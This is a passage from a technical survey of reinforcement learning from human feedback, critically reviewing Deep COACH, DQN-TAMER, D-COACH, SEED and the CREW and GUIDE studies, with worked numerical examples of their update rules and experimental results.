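Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz compared their own method with DQN-TAMER in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (2021). The agent controlled a simulated two-joint arm and earned a reward whenever the tip was very close to a target. The trainer was again a program, a fully trained DQN that gave positive feedback for actions it rated as best or nearly best. The researchers reversed some of its feedback at random.

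Testing settings takes people's time, so a user can rarely try many before training starts. Wei and colleagues therefore averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen settings. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer account of the same work by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, also reports the best of ten settings, each run ten times. The table compares DQN-TAMER with plain DQN by the area under the learning curve.

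| Correct signals | Average of 100 settings | Best of ten settings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% better (not significant) | 25% better |
| 75% | 1% better (not significant) | 1% better (not significant) |
| 60% | 6% worse | 11% better |

With untuned settings, DQN-TAMER gave no reliable benefit even when every signal was correct, and with poor feedback it did significantly worse than an agent with no trainer. The results for the best settings look better, but picking the best of ten also favours lucky runs. Without luck, it is hard to explain why feedback that was 60% correct helped more than feedback that was 75% correct.

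The human reward model also kept its influence much longer than in the original experiments. Wei and colleagues stopped the feedback after 10,000 steps and chose decay factors between 0.99997 and 0.999997, so α_h was still between 0.74 and 0.97 then. They also set α_q to 1 − α_h, which gave the environment reward very little weight early on. A faster decay might have limited the damage from wrong feedback, but good feedback would also have lost its influence sooner. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a different schedule might suit less accurate trainers better, but finding it would take more experiments, which are expensive with real people.

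### A car that learned from facial expressions

The one demonstration with a human trainer used a GoPiGo3, a small robot car, in a physical maze. A camera filmed the trainer's face, and a convolutional network called MicroExpNet sorted the expression into one of eight categories. The system treated "happy" as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. The study used camera images only for this feedback, not for the agent's view of the maze.

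The network mistook good feedback for bad, or the reverse, in about 15% of the expressions. If these errors are random, a good action still receives an average label of 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.7, and a bad one −0.7. The errors weaken the signal but do not change which action looks better, so the car could plausibly learn despite them. Errors that keep affecting the same action would be more harmful, because more feedback would not average them out.

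Arakawa and colleagues report that the car learned to navigate the maze, and they published a video of it. They do not give the training time or success rate, or compare the car with one that learned without a trainer. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not how reliably they do so or how much the facial expressions helped.

The museum study is a larger test of whether faces can replace button presses. Li and colleagues used recordings of 498 people to train a network to predict from two seconds of video whether the trainer had pressed "good" or "bad". Its accuracy was 66% for people who had been told only to use the keys and 70% for those who had been told their faces would count too. It was 73% for people competing with family or friends, and 78% for those both competing and using their faces.

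Li and colleagues then trained new agents on the recorded games, using the predicted feedback instead of the real presses. In the first three groups, these agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, they scored about 10, compared with about 20 when every "good" or "bad" was correct. These agents used TAMER and had no environment reward to correct them, so DQN-TAMER might have done better with the same predictions.

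Even this test was easier than relying on faces alone, because Li and colleagues used the trainers' faces only at moments when the trainers had also pressed a key. Without key presses, a robot must also work out whether an expression is meant as feedback. Li and colleagues did not consider their system ready for live training, partly because people may smile for reasons unrelated to the agent.

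## Deep COACH: training a policy network in Minecraft (2019)

Deep COACH uses the trainer's feedback to update the policy directly, as COACH did with the TurtleBot, whereas Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER learn to predict that feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues had planned to replace the TurtleBot's hand-written image processing with learned features. Arumugam, Lee, Saskin and Littman took up this plan in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using a learned encoder and a small neural network to train agents from raw pixels in Minecraft, a 3D building game.

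COACH uses each press for a single update, which is too little to train a neural network. Arumugam and colleagues expected trainers to become frustrated if they could not see their feedback change the agent's behaviour, and to give up if they had to keep repeating the same feedback. Most of their changes to COACH are meant to make the agent respond visibly after a few presses.

### A small policy on a frozen encoder

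At each step, the agent receives one 84 × 84 colour image, and an encoder reduces its 21,168 numbers (three per pixel) to 100. As in Deep TAMER, the encoder is half of an autoencoder and does not change during the session. Arumugam and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images collected by a random policy in the room where the agents would later learn. It has roughly 900,000 parameters and the same layers as the 2015 version of DQN, except for a smaller fully connected layer and the 100 outputs.

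The trainer's feedback changes only the two fully connected layers after the encoder. These layers have no more than 30 hidden units and produce a probability for each of three actions: walk forward, rotate left and rotate right. If the first layer has 30 units and the second has one output per action, they have 3,030 + 93 = 3,123 parameters, or about 0.3% of the network.

The trainers gave fewer than 100 feedback signals, so the policy had more than 30 trainable parameters per signal. Deep TAMER's Bowling sessions had fewer than three per signal. The feedback alone therefore could not determine the policy. The method depends on the encoder's 100 numbers making the right behaviour easy to express, which is plausible in a bare room with one gold block.

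According to Arumugam and colleagues, freezing the encoder prevents feedback from damaging the image features and lets the same encoder serve several tasks in the same surroundings. They used one encoder for both of their tasks. If each step supplied one image, collecting the encoder's training images took about 10,000 steps, compared with 500 for one training session.

Poole and Lee describe Deep COACH as COACH combined with a DQN. It borrows DQN's convolutional layers and the idea of replay, but it does not learn a Q-function.

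### Storing whole windows of behaviour

DQN's memory stores single steps. Deep COACH's feedback replay buffer stores windows, each of which is a run of steps that ends with a feedback signal. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It encodes the current image, takes the action with the highest probability, and records that probability, p.
2. It adds the state, action and probability from one step earlier to the current window. The one-step shift allows for the trainer's reaction time.
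3. If the trainer has pressed a key, it cuts the window to its last ten steps, stores it in the buffer together with the press, and starts an empty window.
4. It draws 16 windows at random from the buffer. For each one, it computes an eligibility trace and multiplies it by +1 or −1, depending on the press. It then averages the 16 results.
5. It adds a term that pushes the action probabilities closer together, and updates the policy.

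The agent updates at every step once the buffer contains a window, even when the trainer gives no feedback. Over 500 steps, it draws up to 8,000 windows. With fewer than 100 windows to draw from, it could use each press 80 times or more on average.

A new window starts after each press, so every action belongs to at most one window. Different presses therefore cannot give the same step contradictory labels, as they could in Deep TAMER's Bowling sessions, where an average step received labels from about three presses. But a second press soon after the first applies only to the steps between them, so a trainer cannot use it to correct feedback on earlier steps.

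In an example with invented numbers, the gold block is to the agent's left. The agent walks forward, turns right by mistake, and then turns left twice. The trainer presses "good". By the time the algorithm draws this window from the buffer, the policy has changed, so every action except the first has a different probability than it had when the agent took it.

| Action | Probability then | Probability now | Ratio (now ÷ then) | Fading | Weight in the update |
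|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Left | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Left | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The update mainly makes the agent more likely to turn left when it sees the last image. It does the same, more weakly, for the image before. It also makes the mistaken right turn slightly more likely. If the trainer had pressed "bad", the update would have made these actions less likely, with the same weights.

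The fading column comes from the decay factor λ, which is 0.35 in Deep COACH. Ignoring the ratios, the last action gets 65% of the credit, the one before it 23%, and the two before that 8% and 3%. The other six actions in a full window share about 1.5%, so the window could have been half as long with little effect.

Arumugam and colleagues write that the trace lets a trainer judge whole sequences of actions, but with these settings the trainer in practice judges about two actions with each press. Deep COACH also lacks an equivalent of the TurtleBot's +4 button, whose trace fades slowly, so a trainer could not teach the agent by luring it along a long route and rewarding it at the end.

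### Correcting for an older policy

The ratios in the table are importance ratios, and they enter the trace like this:

e ← λe + [π(s, a) / p] × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the action's probability under the current policy, and p is its probability when the agent took it. The last factor is the same as in COACH, where dividing by π(s, a) corrects for how often the agent takes each action. For a stored action, that frequency depended on the older policy, so the update needs to divide by p instead. Multiplying by the ratio does this by cancelling π(s, a), which leaves ∇π(s, a) / p.

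The ratios come from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012), which presents a way for an agent to improve one policy while acting according to another. Suppose an older policy chose forward, left and right with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the current policy would choose them with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. In 100 stored steps from the same state, there would be about 50 forward moves, 30 left turns and 20 right turns. Dividing each current probability by the older one gives ratios of 0.4, 2 and 1. Multiplying the counts by these ratios gives 20, 60 and 20, which is the mix of actions the current policy would have produced.

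Deep COACH simplifies the method by applying each ratio only to its own action. Degris and colleagues multiply the whole trace by each new ratio, including the part left over from earlier steps, so an earlier action loses credit if the current policy would no longer take the actions that followed it. The change makes little difference with a λ of 0.35, because earlier actions get little credit anyway.

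### An agent that always takes its first choice

The correction works only if the agent chooses its actions at random, using the probabilities its policy assigns. Degris and colleagues assume that the policy collecting the data gives every action at least some minimum probability. A Deep COACH agent always takes the most likely action, so the others have zero probability of being chosen.

In the example above, the older policy would have walked forward 100 times out of 100. Weighting these moves by 0.4 makes them count as 40, but no weight can add the missing turns. The recorded probability p should also have been 1 instead of 0.5, because the agent was certain to walk forward.

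Arumugam and colleagues concede that the theory requires actions to be sampled at random. Their agent instead takes the most likely action, because a trainer would find random choices hard to understand or judge, which they call "a significant usability cost". They argue that the update still changes the policy in broadly the way it should. They also describe taking the most likely action as consistent with COACH, although the published algorithm for Real-time COACH samples at random.

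In Deep COACH, the ratio is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb than as a correction. It gives a stored action more weight if the policy has come to favour it and less if the policy has moved away from it. The ratio cannot exceed 3, because the agent takes the most likely of three actions, which always has a probability of at least 1/3. If the agent sampled its actions, an unlikely one could have a far larger ratio and dominate an update.

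Like a TAMER agent, an agent without random choices tries something new only after enough presses of "bad" have changed its first choice. This fits the experiments, where most of the early feedback was negative.

### Why the policy has to stay undecided

The further ahead the first choice is, the more "bad" presses it takes before another action becomes the most likely. In a softmax policy, one "bad" lowers the chosen action's preference score by the learning rate times (1 − π), where π is that action's probability, so a press has less effect when the action is more probable.

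The following table compares two policies whose first choice is to walk forward. It uses a learning rate of 0.05, treats the scores as directly adjustable, and applies each press once.

| | Nearly uniform policy | Peaked policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of forward, left, right | 36%, 33%, 31% | 98%, 1%, 1% |
| Change in the score for "forward" after the first "bad" | −0.032 | −0.001 |
| "Bad" presses needed before the agent turns | 2 | About 700 |

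A trainer would see the first agent respond almost at once and would probably give up on the second. Replay would reduce the number of presses both agents need, since it turns each press into many updates, but the peaked policy would still change far more slowly.

To keep the policy close to uniform, Arumugam and colleagues used entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

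H = −Σₐ π(s, a) ln π(s, a).

With three actions, it is highest, at about 1.1, when they are equally likely, and 0 when one of them is certain. At every step, the algorithm moves the policy in the direction that raises the entropy for the current image, multiplied by a coefficient β. The full update is

Δθ = α × [average of (press × trace) + β × ∇H],

with β = 1.5. For the peaked policy in the table, the entropy term lowers the score for "forward" almost seven times as strongly as one "bad" does.

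The two parts of the update can also balance. Suppose every window in the buffer contains a single action, always the same one on the same image, with a press of "good" and a ratio of 1. The praise raises the action's score in proportion to 1 − π. The entropy term lowers it in proportion to

1.5 × π × (1 − π) × ln(π / q),

where q is the probability of each of the other two actions. The two are equal when π is about 60%. Even constant praise therefore leaves the policy far from certain. The agent nevertheless takes the praised action every time, because it only needs to be the most likely one.

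Poole and Lee explain the entropy term as a way to encourage exploration, which is its usual purpose. It would make behaviour more random if the agent sampled its actions, but this agent does not, so the term only makes the agent's first choice easier to change.

The same property makes the agent less stable. If two presses can change the agent's preferred action, a few unrepresentative samples from the buffer can too, and the agent may then abandon something it has already learned. Arumugam and colleagues observed such lapses.

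Another reason to limit how certain the policy can become is that the agent may train repeatedly on a mistake. After the first press, the buffer contains only one window, and the agent trains on it at every step until the second press. If the first press was wrong, or the window contained behaviour that the trainer did not mean to judge, the agent would keep learning the error. Arumugam and colleagues assumed that most feedback would be consistent, so that later presses would outweigh such errors. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), which presents a method for filtering out wrong feedback, supports this assumption only when feedback is plentiful. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH could still learn, though slowly, when 40% of the signals were wrong, but with limited feedback its performance got significantly worse.

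### Replaying old judgements

Replay does not fit well with how COACH treats feedback, because the trainer judged each stored action against the agent's behaviour at the time, and that behaviour may have changed since.

Suppose an agent in the Minecraft room usually walks into walls. It then makes a wide, slow turn towards the gold block, and the trainer presses "good" because this is an improvement. The policy gave that turn a probability of 0.36. Later, the agent can reach the block more directly and the trainer would punish the wide turn, but the buffer still contains the old praise. That praise counts double if the policy now gives the turn a probability of 0.72, because the importance ratio is 2, and counts for a quarter if the probability has fallen to 0.09, which makes the ratio 0.25.

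The ratio therefore weakens outdated praise for actions that the agent has already given up, and strengthens it for habits that the trainer still has to break. The ratio never turns praise into punishment, because that would require information about the trainer's current opinion of the action, which the algorithm can get only from a new press.

Silence also has a different effect in Deep COACH than in COACH, where a trainer can stop praising an action once the agent has learned it and the policy stays as it is. A Deep COACH agent keeps training on the earlier praise at full strength. Each signal is +1 or −1, and the buffer stores only windows that end in a press, so it has no record that the praise has faded.

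As in Deep TAMER, early presses have the most influence. Over a session of 500 steps, the algorithm draws a window from step 50 at least nine times as often as one from step 450. The early windows come from when the policy differed most from what it later became.

This matters less in a task such as finding the gold block in a small room, where turning towards the block is right throughout training and old and new judgements mostly agree. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that takes more account of changing standards. It turns the trainer's scores into comparisons between pieces of behaviour from the same short period, so it does not compare early scores with late ones.

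### Two tasks in one room

Arumugam and colleagues built both tasks with Project Malmö, a platform for AI experiments in Minecraft. The room was a 10-by-10 grid of cells with a gold block in the centre. Two of the four authors trained the agents. They performed similarly, so the results combine their sessions. Each trainer did a warm-up run before every recorded run and left several hours between trials to reduce bias.

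In the first task, goal navigation, the agent started at a random place facing the gold block and had to reach it. The program gave 200 points for reaching the block and −1 for each step, but the agent did not receive this score. An episode ended when the agent reached the block or after 200 steps, so an agent that failed scored −200. Each algorithm had five trials.

Deep COACH agents reached the block consistently after a few episodes. This was a modest test, since the block was never more than a few cells away. If "facing" means the block was straight ahead, an agent could succeed just by walking forward.

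The second task, perimeter patrol, was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Each algorithm had three runs of 500 steps. At every step, Arumugam and colleagues recorded two measurements instead of a score. The agent's distance from the centre should stay fairly constant. The angle between its starting position and its current position, as seen from the centre, should rise or fall steadily and jump back with each lap.

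At first, the agents crossed the room or lingered in corners. The Deep COACH agents later settled into the sawtooth pattern. Towards the end, they sometimes cut through the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to a few updates from the buffer that made the agents briefly forget what they had learned. The agents almost always recovered after a few more updates. The trainers gave somewhat more feedback during these lapses and almost none afterwards.

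Arumugam and colleagues point out that a conventional agent would not learn to patrol if it were rewarded at each corner and penalized for crossing the middle, because it would stay in one corner and collect the reward forever. Rewarding clockwise progress near the wall instead would avoid this problem, so the task does not rule out a conventional agent.

Patrolling is also simpler to express as a policy than as a reward. The agent only has to walk forward until a wall is close and then turn right, which it can do from the current image without remembering where it has been. This suits a method in which the trainer judges individual actions.

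The trainers gave less feedback as the agents improved, which Arumugam and colleagues interpret as a sign that feedback depends on the agent's policy. A simpler explanation is that most of the early presses were "bad", and trainers have less to punish when an agent makes fewer mistakes, even if their standards never change. Feedback to the Deep TAMER agents declined too. The virtual dog experiment is much better evidence that feedback depends on the policy.

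### How long a session took

Deep COACH agents learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals. A Bowling session with Deep TAMER took about as long but used on the order of 1,000 signals. The tasks were too different for this comparison to show which method needs less feedback.

The trainers also had more time to react than in ordinary play. Minecraft normally updates its world every 50 milliseconds, but Arumugam and colleagues slowed this to every 250 milliseconds, a fifth of the usual speed. Fifteen minutes of training therefore covered about three minutes of play at normal speed.

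The Deep COACH paper gives two different lengths for a step, just over one second in one place and four actions per second in another. A 500-step patrol run would take more than eight minutes at the first length and about two at the second, so the first is much closer to the reported training time. The figure of four per second may refer to the game's updates, which came four times a second.

The difference affects how the settings would carry over to another task. The one-step delay is either about a second or a quarter of a second, and the last four actions, which get almost all the credit, cover either about four seconds or one. If a step did last just over a second, the low λ is less surprising, because credit in Minecraft would fall to about a third over one step, while on the TurtleBot, credit for an ordinary press fell to about a fifth within one second.

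### The comparison with linear COACH

Arumugam and colleagues also trained agents with the original COACH, using a linear policy on the encoder's 100 outputs. These agents sometimes reached the gold block but failed completely in other episodes, and they never patrolled regularly. Some got stuck repeating one action, and feedback could not change it.

Arumugam and colleagues suspect that this came from mapping a large input directly to a few outputs. A more direct explanation is that once an action's probability is close to 100%, the factor 1 − π in the COACH update is close to 0, so pressing "bad" has almost no effect. The agent also almost never takes any other action, so the trainer has little chance to praise one.

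On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues had used a variant of the update that changes the preference scores directly instead of following the policy gradient. It does not contain this factor, so "bad" feedback lowers the score by the same amount whether the policy is peaked or undecided. They chose it because the robot learned faster with it. Arumugam and colleagues describe COACH only with the ordinary policy gradient, for which locking is a known risk.

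The linear agents shared the encoder, learning rate and value of λ with Deep COACH. They lacked the hidden layer, replay buffer and entropy term, and used a different optimiser (the rule for updating weights from gradients). The experiment therefore shows that the changes helped as a set, but not that a linear policy was the problem. A linear policy with strong entropy regularisation might not have locked. Arumugam and colleagues call their changes critical for learning from images, but they did not remove them one at a time to see which mattered.

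### The comparison with Deep TAMER

Arumugam and colleagues used the same encoder and small network for Deep TAMER, but the network output predicted feedback instead of action probabilities. Each press applied to the actions taken 0.2 to 2.0 seconds earlier, a range about half as long as the one Warnell and colleagues used for Bowling.

In goal navigation, the Deep TAMER agents also learned within a few episodes to reach the block consistently. The main difference was that they needed a substantial number of presses before their behaviour changed at all. In perimeter patrol, they did clearly worse than the Deep COACH agents. They went around the room but stopped often, and in some runs they forgot what they had learned and never recovered.

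The agents also got stuck turning left and right in a loop. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to feedback presses that applied to overlapping ranges of actions, combined with two actions that undo each other. Suppose an agent alternates between left and right, and the trainer presses "good" after each left turn and "bad" after each right turn. If each press applies equally to the last two actions, every left turn receives a +1 from its own press and a −1 from the next, while every right turn receives a −1 and then a +1. Both average 0, so the model cannot learn which is better, however often the trainer presses. Turning left and then right also returns the agent to nearly the same view, and the cycle repeats.

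Deep COACH avoids this problem because the trainer's press closes the window. If the trainer judges every turn, each window contains one action and one judgement. The problem would have been less serious for Deep TAMER in Bowling, where the next action cannot undo a throw and each ball gives the trainer a clear result to judge.

Less frequent training may be a simpler explanation for the slow start. The Deep TAMER agents trained on their buffer only at every tenth step, as in Bowling, while the Deep COACH agents did so at every step. Ten steps take half a second in Bowling, but would have taken more than ten seconds in Minecraft if each step lasted just over a second. Over 500 steps, a Deep TAMER agent made about 50 updates from its buffer, plus one for each new press, while a Deep COACH agent made almost 500.

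Arumugam and colleagues chose the settings for all the algorithms by what they call prolonged but informal tuning. They knew their own method best, and as trainers they knew how each algorithm worked. For these reasons, and because there were only five trials in one task and three in the other, the comparison is weak evidence that Deep COACH is better in general. The looping is more convincing because it follows from how Deep TAMER assigns credit, although a narrower range might have prevented it.

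### Missing comparisons

Arumugam and colleagues did not train a conventional deep reinforcement learning agent on either task. Poole and Lee therefore consider it unknown how much Deep COACH improves on such an agent, and they note that there were few test environments. A conventional agent could have trained on the score that goal navigation already had, and comparing the two would have shown whether 10 to 15 minutes is fast for a room this small.

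They also chose not to run any Atari games, although they suspected that their method would need less experience than preference learning there. As a result, there are no Bowling results to compare directly with Deep TAMER's. Deep COACH might have had trouble with Bowling at its default settings, because trainers typically pressed a key 40 to 80 steps after the throw and a Deep COACH window contains at most ten steps. Deep COACH would need a longer delay, longer windows or a slower decay.

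The largest gap is that the study did not test trainers who had no knowledge of the algorithm. Arumugam and colleagues say they wanted to show what the method could do, not that most users would succeed with it. They proposed a larger study in which trainers without this knowledge would use both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER on several tasks. It would measure how well the agents performed, how easy they were to train, and how satisfied the trainers were.

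## Later tests with other encoders, other feedback and more trainers (2019–2026)

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH both freeze their encoder before the human training session starts, so it cannot adapt to scenes that random play never produced. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, kept training the encoder along with the policy during the session. They tested this with ten trainers on two driving tasks, and then on real robots.

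### Corrections instead of praise and blame

In enhanced D-COACH, the trainer presses an arrow key to show the direction in which an action should change, rather than judging how good the action was. The method is not a version of Deep COACH, and its "COACH" stands for "Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans".

Suppose that steering runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and a car steers at 0.1 where it should turn left. The trainer presses the left arrow. The algorithm shifts the action by a fixed amount, say 0.5, and trains the policy to produce −0.4 for that image. In general, the label is

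a + h × e,

where a is the action, h is the direction of the correction (−1 or 1) and e is the size of the shift.

A correction carries more information than a press of "bad", which would have ruled out 0.1 without indicating whether to steer left or right. But corrections work only for actions that vary along a scale, and the trainer has to know which way to change them. Someone who can count fallen pins but doesn't know how to throw better could praise and blame a bowling agent but not correct it.

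The algorithm stores the last 1,000 corrections and replays them, much as Deep TAMER replays feedback. Corrections can also go out of date, so if later presses bring the steering for that image to −0.8, replaying the old label pulls it back towards −0.4. The algorithm eventually discards the oldest labels, whereas Deep TAMER keeps every signal for the whole session.

### An encoder that learns during the session

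The policy shares its image-processing layers with an autoencoder. After every correction, and at every tenth step, the algorithm updates the policy on eight stored examples. If the autoencoder still reconstructs these images poorly, the algorithm updates it too. Once the reconstruction error falls below a threshold, the algorithm freezes the shared layers so that policy updates cannot degrade them. It resumes training them if the agent reaches scenes that the autoencoder cannot yet reconstruct.

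Pérez-Dattari and colleagues first tested the parts of this scheme using a program as the trainer, which compared each action with that of a well-trained policy and gave corrections on up to 60% of steps. The tasks were Car Racing, in which the agent sees a track from above, and Duckie Racing, in which a simulated robot car follows a road using its own camera. For comparison, they also tested DDPG, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, which learned from the environment reward. Each agent trained for 20 minutes, measured at the speed at which a person would watch it, and the results are averages of 30 runs.

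| Version | Car Racing | Duckie Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, with freezing | Learned well | Learned well |
| Autoencoder, never frozen | Learned well, then lost some of its skill after 10 minutes | No noticeable difference from freezing |
| No autoencoder | Less than half the full version's score after 20 minutes | Caught up after 17 minutes, but learned about five times more slowly |
| DDPG | No noticeable improvement | No improvement |

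Corrections alone could train the image layers in Duckie Racing, though slowly. Reconstructing the images made learning much faster in both tasks, probably in part because the road takes up much of the picture. Autoencoders preserve small objects less well, and neither task tests that.

Ten people aged 20 to 27 then trained agents for up to 20 minutes on each task. The new version took about 45% less of the trainers' time in Car Racing, and over 80% less in Duckie Racing, than an earlier version of D-COACH that used a separately trained autoencoder. With the earlier version, trainers first had to drive the car themselves to supply images for the autoencoder, which in both tasks took longer than the new version needed to reach its best level. Once it had its encoder, the earlier version learned almost as fast as the new one.

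The saving therefore came from skipping the demonstrations. It would not carry over to Deep TAMER or Deep COACH, because they collect their images by random play, which takes no human time. They could still use this approach to get an encoder that adapts when the agent's behaviour leads to new scenes. Boney and colleagues' simulated cheetah could not recover after flipping over because its encoder was frozen.

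In six minutes, an experienced trainer taught a real Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot, to drive. A robot arm with three joints and an overhead camera learned within 20 minutes to push an object out of its workspace and to follow an object. Over seven 15-minute sessions of following the object, the arm's average distance from it fell. These trials show that a person can teach a robot from camera images within minutes by correcting it. However, they had no comparison method and provide little evidence about teaching with praise and blame.

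### TAMER on a robot arm

A test of praise and blame on a robot arm went badly for TAMER. Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, gave a Franka arm three tasks:

- sweeping a toy into a dustpan with a broom
- putting a toy in a drawer and closing it
- cooking a toy hot dog, by placing a skillet on a stove, a sausage in the skillet and then the sausage in a bun

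With the same amount of feedback as their own method, SEED, TAMER did not complete any of the tasks once. SEED learned all three.

SEED starts with a library of ready-made skills, such as picking up an object at a given position. The agent chooses a skill and a position, and a display marks the choice on a camera picture. The trainer presses "good" or "bad" before the robot arm moves, and the arm carries out only approved choices. Most early choices are bad, so the algorithm trains on equal numbers of approved and rejected examples once it has some of each.

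The TAMER agent instead chose every small movement of the arm, and the trainer judged each one. One SEED skill takes about 100 such movements. Putting the toy away takes three skills, so a trainer could judge a whole attempt with three presses in SEED but would need about 300 in TAMER. The TAMER agent also had to learn how to grasp, which SEED's skills already included.

Hiranaka and colleagues also offered the TAMER agent an environment reward for success, but an agent that never succeeds can learn little from it. Their implementation of TAMER did learn quickly on a short simulated task, in which the arm only had to reach a fixed area and a program gave the feedback.

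Images did not cause the failure, since both methods received between 6 and 15 numbers, such as the positions of the objects, which the system estimated with depth cameras. The evidence is thin, because one person trained the robot twice on each task. The result still illustrates a difficulty for Deep TAMER and Deep COACH: when a task takes hundreds of small movements, a better encoder does not reduce the number of judgements it needs. Bowling and Minecraft are easier to judge, because a Bowling trainer can judge a throw that lasts a few seconds by its result, and a Minecraft trainer can judge a turn at once.

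### Fifty trainers and three visual tasks

Arumugam and colleagues had called for a larger study of trainers who did not know the algorithm. Two 2024 studies by a team at Duke University, *CREW* and *GUIDE*, largely provided this, each with 50 recruited adults. The trainers earned $20 per session and learned the rules of each task from a video. One of the researchers, Nicholas Waytowich, had also worked on Deep TAMER.

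The team used three tasks, all with images of 100 by 100 pixels as input:

- In Bowling, the agent makes one decision per roll. It chooses three numbers: where to release the ball, how far the ball rolls before it turns, and in which direction it turns. Each roll starts with ten pins and earns one point for every pin that falls, so the maximum over ten rolls is 100.
- In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze for a chest. It sees the maze from above, but only the parts it has already explored. At each step, it chooses a point to go to, and a separate program plans the movement. A step costs 1 point, reaching the treasure earns 10, and an episode ends after 15 seconds.
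- In Hide-and-Seek, the agent has to catch another player in the same kind of maze. The other player follows simple rules and runs away when the agent comes close.

Neither paper describes pretraining the encoder, which had three convolutional layers and learned along with the rest of the agent. The *CREW* agents trained on copies of the images shifted by up to 8% of their width and height, a common way to teach a network to treat an object the same when its position changes slightly.

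The team also gave trainers short tests of reflexes and spatial reasoning. Trainers with higher scores tended to train better agents, so both papers report results for the 15 highest scorers separately.

### An actor and a critic for Deep TAMER

c-Deep TAMER, the Duke team's version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, uses two networks. The critic, F(s, a), is the human reward model. The actor, A(s), looks at the images and produces an action. They have the losses

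critic: ‖F(s, a) − f‖

actor: −F(s, A(s)),

where f is the trainer's feedback on action a. Minimising the critic's loss brings its predictions closer to the feedback. Minimising the actor's loss makes the actor choose actions for which the critic predicts more praise.

Suppose a trainer has praised throws from position 0.4 and punished throws from position 0.2, and the actor now outputs 0.3. The critic's prediction should rise as the position moves from 0.2 to 0.4. The algorithm computes the slope of the prediction at 0.3 and changes the actor's weights so that its next throw starts slightly closer to 0.4, without having to compare all possible positions.

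The critic can learn such a slope only if the agent has tried different actions in similar situations. c-Deep TAMER therefore adds a little random noise to each action, whereas the original always took the action with the highest prediction. The rest of the method is close to the original, including the two buttons and the feedback replay buffer. Each press applies to the steps 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier in Bowling, as in 2017, and 0.2 to 1 second earlier in the mazes.

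Neither loss contains the environment reward, so c-Deep TAMER learns only from the trainer. *CREW* compared it with DDPG and a similar method, SAC, both of which learned only from the environment reward for the same length of time. Training lasted 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each maze task. With the 15 highest-scoring trainers, c-Deep TAMER finished about 10 points ahead in Bowling and learned faster in Find Treasure. In Hide-and-Seek, it did about as well as the other methods. The pattern was similar across all 50 trainers.

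These results support part of the 2017 claim under harder conditions. People with no special knowledge could teach an agent from images in 10 minutes, and in one maze task their feedback was more useful than the task's own reward. But the advantage was far smaller than in Atari Bowling, and it disappeared when the target could run away.

### GUIDE adds the trainer's score to the task's reward

With GUIDE, the trainer gives feedback by moving the mouse over a window beside the game instead of pressing buttons. The mouse's position sets a score between −1 and 1, which the system reads at every step. In the maze tasks, this yields about two scores a second, or 1,200 in 10 minutes. By comparison, a Deep TAMER trainer pressed a key about 720 times in 15 minutes of Atari Bowling.

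The constant stream of scores also makes delay simpler to handle. GUIDE shifts all scores back by a fixed time, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the mazes. The Duke team chose these values by trying the system themselves. Each step then receives a single label, which avoids the conflicting labels that overlapping presses can produce. But a trainer who reacts unusually fast or slowly will consistently score the wrong steps.

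GUIDE then adds the score to the environment reward,

r = r_human + r_env,

and trains a DDPG agent on the sum. The discount factor is 0.99, so this agent looks far ahead, unlike c-Deep TAMER.

Adding human feedback to the reward had often worked badly before GUIDE. It was the worst of the four methods that Knox and Stone compared in 2012, and in Arakawa and colleagues' maze, its benefit disappeared when feedback arrived late. GUIDE corrects for the delay, and the rewards in its maze tasks also protect it from the positive circuits problem. The agent loses 1 point per step and the trainer can add at most 1, so an agent that circled to constant praise would net at most 0 per step, while reaching the treasure earns 10. Without the penalty, circling until time ran out would be a good strategy.

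There is a known way to add a bonus without changing which policy is best. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the bonus has to be a discounted difference,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a fixed value to every state, s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the one it enters. Apart from discounting, an agent that gains a bonus by moving to a better state loses it again by moving back, so it cannot profit from a loop. A trainer's scores do not follow this rule. If the trainer is wrong about what helps, a GUIDE agent can therefore settle on a policy that earns praise but does the task less well. DQN-TAMER avoids this in the long run by phasing out the human reward model.

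GUIDE does not phase out the trainer's feedback. While the trainer is present, another network learns to predict the scores from the images and actions. The trainer stops after 10 minutes, and this network then supplies the scores for another 10 minutes of training. The system sets aside one episode in five and tests the network's predictions on those episodes, to check that the network has not merely memorised the session.

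### Why every method did about equally well in Bowling

In *GUIDE*, all the methods reached similar scores in Bowling, and GUIDE had only a slight advantage over plain DDPG. This seems to conflict with the 2017 experiment, in which people taught Deep TAMER to play well while Double DQN and A3C learned nothing useful in the same time.

But the new game lacks the delayed reward that best explains why those agents failed. The agent makes one decision and then sees how many pins fall, so a trainer watching the same roll has little to add. DDPG's success is further evidence that the trainers in 2017 helped mainly by giving prompt feedback, although having only one decision per roll also makes the game easier in other ways.

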